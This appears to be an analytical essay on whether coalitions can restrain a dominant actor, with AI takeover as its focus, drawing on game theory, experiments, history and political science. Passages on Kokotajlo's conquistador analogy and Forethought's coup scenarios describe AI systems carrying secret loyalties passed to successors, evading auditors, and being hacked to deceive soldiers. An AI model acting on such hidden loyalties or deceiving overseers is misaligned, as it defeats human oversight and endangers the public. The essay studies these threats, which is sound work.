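Finally, fighting can destroy the prize. Suppose ten equal groups all copy a strategy of attack, and the fighting destroys 80% of the prize. A coalition of nine groups still gets 90% of the remainder, but this is only 18% of the original prize. If the rival minds such losses less than the coalition does, it can demand concessions by threatening to fight. The theorem guarantees only the coalition's share relative to its rival, but people who would have to live through the war also care about other things, such as how much it destroys.

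### Which coalitions hold together

The temptation to drop a partner is central to *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006). In its model, a group with more guns can eliminate a group with fewer and take everything. The winners can then turn on each other, because a smaller group leaves more for each remaining member. The economist Gordon Tullock thought this process would tend to reduce a junta to one man, as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin recount in a later paper, but in their 2006 model it can stop sooner.

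Each person i has a fixed amount of power, γᵢ, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A ruling coalition must satisfy two constraints:

- The power constraint is that it has more than a fraction α of the society's total power, where α is at least one half. Such a coalition is winning.
- The enforcement constraint is that it is self-enforcing, which means that no winning subgroup could expel the rest and then itself hold together.

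The members divide the prize in proportion to their power. They cannot commit to any other division, and people they expel cannot return. A member with power γᵢ in a coalition with power γ therefore gets γᵢ/γ of the prize and prefers the coalition to be as weak as possible. Any two winning coalitions have at least one member in common, and any shared member chooses the weaker coalition. So the ruling coalition is the least powerful of those that satisfy both constraints.

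One can find the self-enforcing coalitions by starting with the smallest groups. A single person is always self-enforcing. Under majority rule (α = 1/2), a pair is self-enforcing only if its members are equally strong, because otherwise the stronger one has a majority within the pair and can expel the other. A group of three can be self-enforcing if no member is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two will refuse because the stronger could then expel him.

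Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with four people, A, B, C and D, who have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11. A, B and C together have 12, and they hold together because no pair among them is self-enforcing. D would like to join two of them against the third, but he is stronger than any two of them combined and could then expel them both. A, B and C foresee this and refuse. They remove D, the strongest of the four, and each gets almost twice what he would have had if all four had shared the prize.

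The same rule gives very different results when the powers change:

| A | B | C | D | Who rules | Their shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | A, B and C | 25%, 33%, 42% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 | D | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | A, C and D | 14%, 38%, 48% |

When D has 13 of the total of 25, he holds more than half, so he rules alone and no agreement among the others can stop him.

When D has 10 and C has grown to 8, A, B and C together have 15 out of 25 and could still defeat D. But C would then be stronger than A and B combined and could expel them, so they can no longer trust him. D can now form a stable coalition with C and either A or B, since 10 is less than 8 + 3. C and D prefer A because he is weaker and takes a smaller share. D therefore survives, even though he is no weaker than before, because C has become too strong to be a safe ally for A and B. If several companies are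 close behind the leader in AI, the rest of the world may face the same problem with the strongest of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people may want to give up some of their guns to become acceptable partners. In the original example, D would have to give up more than half of his. If he cut his power from 10 to 4.5, A and B would choose him over C as their third member, and his share would rise from nothing to 39%. A leading AI developer might struggle to make such an offer convincing. It can destroy chips in front of inspectors, but if it deletes a model, others cannot easily be sure that no copy remains.

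In this model, adding or removing one member under majority rule always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. If the members have roughly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on (one less than a power of two) are stable. A group of four is unstable because three of its members can expel the fourth and then stay together. A group of seven is stable because any smaller majority within it would have four, five or six members and would itself be unstable.

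Real alliances also come in other sizes, partly because things like treaties, trade and habit help hold their members together. The model also leaves out the cost of fighting and assumes that everyone knows how strong the others are. Its more general lesson is that members restrain themselves when they fear being eliminated next, but this fear helps only while no member is strong enough to rule alone.

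A coalition that removes D also does nothing for people outside it. In the model, A, B and C divide the whole prize among themselves because they can, so everyone else is ruled by three actors instead of one. Nothing in the coalition's agreement limits what its members do to others.

### Would AI allies expel the humans?

Kokotajlo predicts that if humans help some AIs to defeat another, the winners will exclude the humans next. The model partly supports this prediction. Suppose A is humanity, with a power of 3, and B and C are AI systems with different goals and powers of 4 and 5. After the three have removed D, B and C could together expel humanity. But B would refuse, because once humanity was gone, C could expel B, so humanity is safe in this example.

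This protection lasts only while humanity's power is greater than the difference in power between the two AIs. If the AIs become ten times as powerful, with 40 and 50, and humanity still has 3, C is stronger than the other two combined and rules alone. Even before that point, humanity's share shrinks as the AIs grow, because coalition members divide the prize according to their power. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest in the situation he has in mind, where AIs become much more powerful than people, and weaker where people still have enough power to decide a contest between AIs.

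The protection also depends on the AIs being unable to make binding promises. If B and C could commit to dividing everything between them in proportion to their present power, both would gain by expelling humanity, with B's share rising from 33% to 44% and C's from 42% to 56%. Kokotajlo thinks that AIs might be able to make such commitments by reading each other's source code. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group that has solved its internal collective action problem as a single individual, so two AIs that could fully trust each other would count as one player with a power of 9 against humanity's 3.

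Making expulsion harder can increase the risk that humanity is expelled. Suppose a group needs more than 60% of the total power to expel the others, perhaps because defence has become easier than attack. C has only 56% of the combined power of B and C, so it can no longer expel B if only the two of them remain. B can therefore safely join C against humanity, and together they have 75% of the total power, enough to expel it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that requiring a larger majority does not necessarily lead to larger ruling coalitions, because it can stabilise smaller groups within them.

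### An experiment with one strong player

Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, tested whether people avoid partners who are too strong. At Wuhan University, 240 participants played in groups of four, and each group divided a prize of 48 units. One strong player had either 7 or 9 votes, and three weak players had 4 votes each. The strong player could win a majority with any one weak player, and the three weak players could also win together. Participants played 15 rounds, and the computer reassigned groups and roles each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

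The experiment had three treatments. With binding agreements, players voted on a coalition and a division of the prize at the same time. With delayed agreements, they first formed a coalition, and its members then voted on the division. The third treatment also delayed the division, but players proposing a coalition could send messages about how they intended to divide the prize.

A delayed division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes, so it mattered whether a strong player had 7 votes or 9. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 7 votes had 64% of the votes and needed his partner's consent, while one with 9 had 69% and could take everything. The two extra votes did not change which coalitions could win a majority.

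| Treatment | Strong player's votes | Strong player in the winning coalition | Strong player's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 7 | 86% | 57% |
| Binding | 9 | 95% | 64% |
| Delayed | 7 | 93% | 47% |
| Delayed | 9 | 49% | 32% |
| Delayed with messages | 7 | 91% | 56% |
| Delayed with messages | 9 | 40% | 26% |

Extra votes hurt the strong player only when agreements were delayed, meaning that players settled the division later. With binding agreements, he did slightly better with 9 votes than with 7, though the difference was not statistically significant. With delayed agreements, the two extra votes cut his average share from 47% to 32%. The three weak players formed the winning coalition in 51% of these games, much as states sometimes ally against a rising power.

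Promises did not help the strong player. Strong players with 9 votes who proposed a division in their messages asked for 49% of the prize on average, but proposed to keep 70% after the coalition formed. More than half of their messages were untrustworthy in this sense, so weak players had good reason to ignore them.

Still, many weak players took the risk of joining the strong player. Even with delayed agreements and a strong player who had 9 votes, 37% of winning coalitions consisted of him and one weak player. The weak partner got 26% of the prize on average, less than the 33% he would have had in a coalition of the weak. In 43% of these pairs, the strong player offered his partner nothing. A coalition against a dangerous leader can therefore fail if one member hopes the leader will be generous, even when its members would do better on average by staying together.

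The games with 7 votes count more heavily against the coalition part of the argument. The strong player had more votes than anyone else, but with delayed agreements 89% of winning coalitions paired him with one weak player, who received 49% of the prize on average. Joining him paid much better than uniting against him. The weak players seem to have cared much more about whether he could cheat them later than about his being the strongest.

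If so, better ways to make promises would not always help a coalition. An AI company that could bind itself to share its profits or technology might win over the partners it needed, one at a time, and leave the rest with nothing. The strong player with 9 votes did this when agreements were binding. But binding promises could also help the others stay united, so the outcome depends heavily on who can make credible promises first.

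The experiment is only modest evidence about contests between states or companies. Participants earned about 43 yuan on average for an hour and a half, nobody could gain or lose votes during a round, and losing a round cost them little. Ke and colleagues also chose the two-thirds rule to make the strong player's extra votes matter. But the result follows the same logic as the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, and it shows that people without training in game theory can see the danger of a strong partner.

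The experiment's rules also suggest what might happen if the strong player's power grew over time. With up to 8 votes, he could not dictate to a single weak partner, so the weak players would compete to join him. With more than 12, he would have a majority alone and they could not stop him. They would have both a reason and the means to unite only between these limits. If his votes doubled every year, he would go from 8 to 12 in about seven months. Weak players who saw this coming could unite earlier, but each would have to turn down a profitable partnership.

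## Whether coalitions form in time

Premise 3 requires the weak to unite in time, even if some of them could profit from a private deal with the strong. Small bands of foragers seem to do this routinely, but states have a much worse record.

### Bands that overrule their leaders

In communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, adult men often treat one another as political equals, even though the African great apes live under dominant individuals and most people live under governments. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that followers in these communities dominate their leaders by disapproving of bossiness and combining against anyone who shows it. He looked for evidence in published descriptions of 48 societies around the world, from hunting bands to more settled groups.

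The mildest sanctions Boehm found were public disapproval and ridicule. If these failed, people disobeyed the leader or deposed him, and as a last resort they killed him. Boehm reports that !Kung communities in southern Africa might execute extremely aggressive men, and that the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who made his own deals with outsiders. The Iliaura in Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man by handing him over to a vengeance party from another people.

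These coalitions form in time because everyone knows everyone else and can tell early when someone is becoming a bully. The bully also has no bodyguards or police to protect him. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one man can kill another by stealth at little risk, much as Hobbes imagined. Killing a man is harder where clans feud, because his relatives may take revenge, but his own clan can put him to death without starting a feud.

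Other anthropologists had explained equality by circumstances, such as nomads being unable to carry much wealth and people being able to walk away from a leader they dislike. Boehm answered that equality also exists among settled farmers and herders, to whom many of these explanations do not apply. That makes a single material cause unlikely, but it does not prove that people everywhere maintained equality on purpose. Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them doubted that they were consciously singling out aggressive men. The psychologists David Erdal and Andrew Whiten also questioned how much of this behaviour was collective, since each person may simply refuse to be dominated. The equality Boehm described was mainly among men.

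### Balancing and its alternatives

There are fewer states than members of a band, but states are slower to trust each other and much harder to remove. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz still expected them to restrain the strongest state. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no higher authority protects states, so each must protect itself. He reasoned that a state much stronger than the rest endangers them all, so the others balance against it. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances.

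Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not just against power. In his account, how threatening a state is depends on its total strength, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 against the Soviet Union, which was poorer but much closer.

A threatened state has two other options. It can pass the buck, which means leaving others to stop the threat, or it can bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side for safety or a share of the spoils. Buck-passing works well if the others succeed. In 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler and expected Germany, France and Britain to exhaust each other. But France fell in six weeks in 1940, and a year later the Soviet Union faced most of the German army with no other great power fighting on the continent.

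### Dominance in world history

Waltz claimed that hegemony (the dominance of one state) leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Modern Europe seems to support him, since Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to dominate the continent for long. But scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History*, European evidence cannot show that the theory holds anywhere else.

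With six other scholars, they tested two claims on older systems of states. One is that states mostly balance against a would-be hegemon. The other is that most systems therefore contain at least two great powers of comparable strength. Their eight case studies range from the Assyrian empire of 900 BC to East Asia in 1900, and include Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas.

The project's findings contradicted both claims. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), the article that summarises the project, reports that lasting hegemonies formed routinely. Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, Rome the Mediterranean, the Mauryan empire most of India, and Qin all of China. Kaufman and colleagues also counted decades in a larger set of systems that covers most of known international history, and found that power was balanced about as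 often as it was unbalanced.

According to the project, threatened states sometimes failed to balance against the leader because they were tempted to leave the fighting to others. They also found it hard to copy the leader's reforms, which would have hurt powerful people at home, and were often unsure which neighbour was the real danger. Even when states did balance, the outcome depended partly on whether the conqueror could administer what it took. If it could, it grew stronger with each victory, and if it could not, it soon overreached. New powers at the edge of the system could also restore a balance, until no powers were left outside it.

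In several of the cases, a coalition formed and then lapsed. In 853 BC about a dozen kings stopped the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria, and their alliance held for several more years. It broke up after a new king seized power in Damascus, its leading member, and in the following century Assyria conquered the former allies one by one. In China, six states repeatedly allied against Qin, which used bribes and offers of territory to break up their alliances. Qin began its final conquests in 230 BC and completed them in only nine years. Qi, the state farthest from Qin, stood aside while the other five fell, and then it surrendered almost without a fight.

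States that balance against the wrong threat can also help a hegemon rise. Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome to protect them against Macedon and the Seleucid empire, which were closer and looked more dangerous. Rome defeated both kingdoms and eventually ruled the Greeks as well.

A coalition does not need everyone to join. The monument the Greeks put up after defeating Persia in 479 BC lists only 31 of their several hundred cities. Many of the others had stayed neutral or joined the Persians.

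The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* and concluded that its stronger versions are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version may still be defensible, in which states feel pressure to balance but do not necessarily achieve a balance. That version does not support premise 3, which requires the pressure to produce a balance.

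Scholars disagree even about whether countries are balancing against the United States now. An article in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue on American power, summarised the view that there was little sign of it, through either military alliances or diplomatic obstruction. A later piece from the Cato Institute argues that counterbalancing is under way, because China's growth has left the United States unable to meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once. If so, the balancing consists mostly of one large country building up its own strength rather than forming alliances, and China took decades to become strong enough.

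### The coalitions against Napoleon

France under the Revolution and Napoleon faced seven coalitions. Britain belonged to all of them and paid for much of the fighting.

| Coalition | Main continental members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Spain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, then Austria made peace |
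| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after its defeat at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | Prussia collapsed and Russia became Napoleon's ally |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria | Austria lost within months |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Napoleon lost at Waterloo |

Austria, Prussia and Russia, France's three strongest continental rivals, did not all fight it together until 1813. Prussia is the clearest example of why. In 1805 it was close to joining Austria and Russia, but it delayed, and after Austerlitz it accepted Hanover from Napoleon instead. The next year it learned that he had offered Hanover back to Britain. It then went to war with France, but Austria had already left the fight, and Prussia lost most of its army within weeks.

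Members could also change sides. Russia fought Napoleon in 1805, allied with him in 1807 and fought him again in 1812. Brooks (2023) observes in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that before 1945, gaining or losing a great power as an ally mattered far more in the short run than anything a state could do to strengthen itself.

The sixth coalition succeeded partly because Napoleon had lost most of his army by invading Russia in 1812. He had taken about 600,000 men, roughly half of them from outside France, including contingents from Austria and Prussia. His enemies had also learned from him. Prussia had reformed its army, drawing heavily on the French example, and in 1813 the allies agreed to retreat whenever they met Napoleon in person and to attack his marshals instead. That autumn at Leipzig they outnumbered him by nearly two to one.

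Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia then dealt with the problem of trust in the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain promised the other three £5 million for the year. When Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France in March 1815, their representatives were already meeting in Vienna. They declared him an outlaw within two weeks, and he lost at Waterloo in June.

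A coalition eventually held, but Napoleon's first abdication came more than eight years after Austerlitz. France's opponents could try again after each failure because France's advantage was not growing fast and Napoleon left the states he defeated in existence. Britain was also safe behind the Channel and could keep funding its allies. If an actor disarmed each opponent it defeated, its opponents would not get five attempts.

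### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell a little over two years later. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses this story to argue against a model of conquest he considers simplistic, in which an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. He has attributed this model to Grace and Christiano, among others.

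Kokotajlo thinks that Cortés won with modest advantages. Spanish steel, horses and guns were better than Aztec weapons, but the Spaniards could still be killed and had little ammunition. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the difference to strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish had practised in earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. He estimates that about 98% of Cortés's army was native. For AI, he concludes that a takeover might look more like a war between groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge, than like a war of humans against robots.

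Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first and then joined him. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed most of his men. Tlaxcala could have killed the survivors but took them in, and the next year its soldiers and those of other cities made up most of the army that besieged the capital. The Aztecs, the strongest power in the region, lost to this coalition.

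The historians Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig stress that the war was largely a Mesoamerican one, in which local rulers pursued their own aims and used the Spaniards against an old enemy. On this reading, Cortés was more a useful newcomer than a mastermind. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the natives as childlike. Writers with these motives may also have exaggerated Spanish cunning, on which Kokotajlo's explanation relies heavily.

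Critics also told Kokotajlo that disease was the main reason the Aztecs fell. He replied that even a 90% loss of population would only reduce the odds against the conquerors from perhaps 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. They objected that a society that loses nine people in ten no longer has a working chain of command, so its power falls by far more than 90%. But the 90% figure fits the century after the conquest better than the months before the siege. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed a much smaller share, though it killed the new Aztec emperor, and it also struck Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three histories. Disease played no part in the third conquest he studied, that of Indian Ocean ports by the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque.

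If Restall and Hassig are right, the case is weak evidence that a clever few can outwit millions, but it is still a serious problem for premise 3. The Tlaxcalans sensibly allied with the Spaniards against the Aztecs, the strongest power they knew. They could compare 500 Spaniards with the Aztecs but could not see Spain, which kept sending more men. They kept some privileges and their own local government, but the Spanish crown ruled Mexico for three centuries. An AI system that offered to help the weaker side in a human conflict could look just as harmless if its allies judged it by the hardware it had at the time and not by how fast it could spread.

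### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. One reason it did not use this lead to dominate the world is that it had very few bombs for most of that time. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Even in 1948 they were unassembled, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. The stockpile reached about 170 in 1949.

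In May 1949, a committee of American officers chaired by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make it surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Stalin seems to have understood these limits, since he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs.

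Other explanations for American restraint are that voters were tired of war and that many officials found an unprovoked nuclear attack abhorrent, although a few prominent people, including von Neumann, favoured striking first. American leaders may also have felt little urgency because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

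The shortage of bombs explains American restraint well in 1946 and 1947, but not later. In 1950 the United States still did not attack, though it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps 5. By then the Soviet threat to Europe and American reluctance must have mattered more. It is therefore risky to infer that an actor with a similar lead in AI would hold back, since that actor might be less reluctant and an AI system can be copied much faster than the first bombs could be built.

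No coalition formed to end the American nuclear monopoly. Most rich countries sided with the United States, which can be read as bandwagoning or, in Walt's terms, as balancing against the greater threat, the Soviet Union. The Soviets ended the monopoly alone, with a crash programme and designs that spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. A single determined rival can therefore end a monopoly if the leader's technique leaks.

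### What the timing depends on

According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, states balance first against existing military strength, although they also consider the population and wealth that could produce it. AI is harder to recognise as a military threat than a visible army, because a data centre that answers customers' questions today could be used to plan cyberattacks tomorrow. AI could help a coalition search satellite images, electricity use and chip sales for signs of a hidden project. It could also help a leader disguise one, or send out so many false alarms that others stop listening. Both uses are conjecture, and so is any claim about which would work better.

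Coalitions have usually been slow to form, so much depends on how fast the leader rises. If a leader is a quarter as strong as everyone else combined and doubles its strength every year while theirs stays the same, it catches up in two years, less time than Cortés needed in Mexico. Growth that fast would also overturn the old rule in Brooks, because a state might gain more from a year of its own growth than from a new ally. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed in 2025 about whether AI could raise military strength so quickly.

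AI might speed up the coalition too. Governments could draft treaties and plan joint operations using agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But governments may also have to persuade their parliaments, which those agents did not have to do. The response to Napoleon in 1815 suggests that a coalition can save time more dependably by having its members, promises and meeting place ready before the emergency.

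Experience has a similar effect. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with far better weapons, yet it kept its independence and modernised, helped by knowing what had happened to China in the Opium War a decade earlier. No state has watched an AI system take over another state, so the first serious attempt might catch everyone unprepared, though a failed attempt would serve as a warning.

Distance used to delay balancing by making threats seem less serious, as it did for Qi. It also protected the coalition's survivors. Britain and Russia outlasted Napoleon because he could not cross the Channel or supply his army deep inside Russia. An AI system that can attack computer networks can reach every country about equally easily, which should give all of them a reason to act at once. But it could also leave the coalition without a safe member to support the others. This is again conjecture,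 and it applies less to territory, which someone still has to occupy.

Allies need to trust each other as well as fear the leader. The Treaty of Chaumont helped by stating exactly what each member owed. AI might make such promises easier to check, for instance by monitoring troop movements or chip shipments for all members equally, if they trusted the monitor. A leader could also use AI to turn the allies against each other. In 260 BC, Qin reportedly spread rumours that persuaded the king of Zhao to replace a cautious general with a reckless one, and Zhao lost its main army. Forged messages and recordings could make such deception easy enough to try on every ally at once, though how often it would work is unknown.

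A leader in AI may also have more to offer than Napoleon did. Napoleon could give Hanover to only one country, while an AI company can sell its models to every possible member of a coalition at little extra cost. If customers rent the model and never hold a copy, these sales spread less of the company's technology. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals, banks and army around a rented model would also have a lot to lose by joining a coalition, because the leader could cut off its access the same day.

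## When a ruler no longer needs other people's obedience

A ruler can face a coalition at home as well as abroad, because soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike. No ruler, however clever, has been able to do without such people, which is one of the best reasons to believe premise 1. An actor that could replace them with obedient machines would escape this domestic constraint, though other states could still ally against it.

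### Why many people obey a few

In about 1552, the French student Étienne de La Boétie asked how a million people can end up serving one man. His essay, *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, answers that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and relies on his subjects for the rest. If they stop supporting him, he will fall without their having to attack him.

Later in the essay, La Boétie explained why people seldom stop obeying a tyrant. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more under those, until millions depend on the tyrant. In the end, almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would gain from freedom. But these followers are also dangerous to him. La Boétie remarked that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

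David Hume took up the same puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they think the government is useful or has a right to rule. A sultan might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to win over his guards.

A ruler who governs by fear still needs other people's obedience, because one man can overpower only a few others by himself. Hume argued that people fear a tyrant largely because they presume that others will obey him. A soldier who expects everyone else to follow orders has good reason to follow them too, even if every man in the army privately hates the ruler. Such a regime can collapse quickly once people learn what the others think. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled his capital in December 1989, a day after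 a crowd began to boo him at a rally.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory turns La Boétie's pyramid of followers into a model. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters whose loyalty the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition may be about half of the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

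Leaders can reward their supporters privately, with money or jobs, or provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads. A leader with millions of supporters can give each of them only a little, so he does better to build roads, while a leader with a hundred supporters can make them all rich and neglect everyone else. If AI reduces the number of people a leader needs, the theory predicts that he will do less for the rest of the population.

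His supporters also have a reason to stay loyal, because a rival who promises them a fortune may drop them once he is in power. Suppose that a leader has $1 billion a year to spend and the selectorate has a million members. A rival offers the leader's supporters the whole budget for one year. After that, he will choose his coalition at random from the selectorate and pay its members what the present leader pays. If supporters value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the leader must pay them these amounts to keep them:

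| Supporters the leader needs | Yearly pay for each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $364 | $182 million |
| 100,000 | $1,100 | $110 million |
| 10,000 | $10,100 | $101 million |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |

Cutting the coalition from 500,000 people to 100,000 saves the leader $72 million a year, but cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 saves less than $1 million. The last thousand can demand nearly as much as a group as the ten thousand did, because a rival could offer them the same budget. So a dictator who automates most of his army still has to share his wealth with the few people he cannot replace, while one who needed nobody would be in a very different position.

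This example leaves out many things, such as the risk that an attempt to change leaders fails. Political scientists also dispute the evidence for the theory. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of its statistical findings disappear when researchers properly adjust for how democratic each country is.

### When soldiers change sides

Ordinary people have sometimes brought down a ruler by refusing to cooperate. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, the nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed. The project began after a workshop challenged Chenoweth's belief that only violence had achieved major political change, according to the Harvard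 Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019).

Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference largely by shifts in loyalty. An armed campaign relies on fairly few people and gives the government an excuse to fight back, whereas a peaceful one can attract far more supporters, including people who used to work for the regime. In the Philippines in 1986, huge crowds protected officers who had rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos, soldiers refused to attack them, and Marcos fled the country. In Burma two years later, the army obeyed orders, killed many protesters and stayed in power.

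People may choose peaceful protest where they already expect soldiers to hold back, which could explain part of the difference in success rates. Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with as many as 65% in the 1990s. Violent ones did even worse, at 8%. Nonviolent campaigns had become smaller on average and relied more on marches and less on strikes, while governments had learned how to divide their opponents. This check on rulers was therefore weakening before any government could replace soldiers with AI.

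### Obedient machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country without human supporters. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that could fully replace soldiers would not need to be loyal to those institutions, and AI systems could also take over the work of officials and striking workers.

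Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be cautious about such robots, but think that competition between countries could rush them. A head of state could reasonably demand that military AI obey him, since he commands the armed forces. Developers might then train a system to follow both the law and his orders without making clear which comes first. He would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

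An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might first replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including some that eventually control weapons. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI were much weaker than the company's. In 2025, it would have been very difficult to put a sophisticated secret loyalty into a major model unnoticed, partly because so many people worked on each model, but automated research would remove the people who might notice.

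Exclusive access to the best AI could help even someone who commands no robots. He might use it to break into military computers, plan a political campaign or design weapons that automated factories then build in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, rebel officers hack the AI system that most of the army relies on for advice and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. The plan works by changing what soldiers presume about each other. Hume thought a tyrant's power to frighten people came from such presumptions. Deception like this may become possible long before robots can replace an army.

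All of these scenarios are conjecture and require AI far more capable than that of 2025. The leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might also go on to dominate other countries.

### Income without taxpayers

Rulers could also stop caring about ordinary people without planning a coup. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would gain little from educating its citizens. Drago and Laine compare such a state to countries that rely on oil or minerals, which often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this pattern the resource curse.

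Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide shares similar to oil's in those two countries, that would suggest governments were becoming less dependent on their citizens.

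But countries with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

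Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. The Sultan of Oman faced such a threat in the 1970s, when he had to fight a long rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat under advanced AI, because surveillance could expose it early and cheap drones could defeat it. If they are right, Oman is a less reassuring exception than it seems, because its people benefited from a kind of leverage that AI might remove.

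Norway is more encouraging. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, an old democracy, so the finding offers some hope, although oil never gave governments a way to replace their armies and civil services, as AI might.

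Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If so, the effect of AI income would depend on whether governments or private companies collect most of it.

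### What could still restrain a ruler

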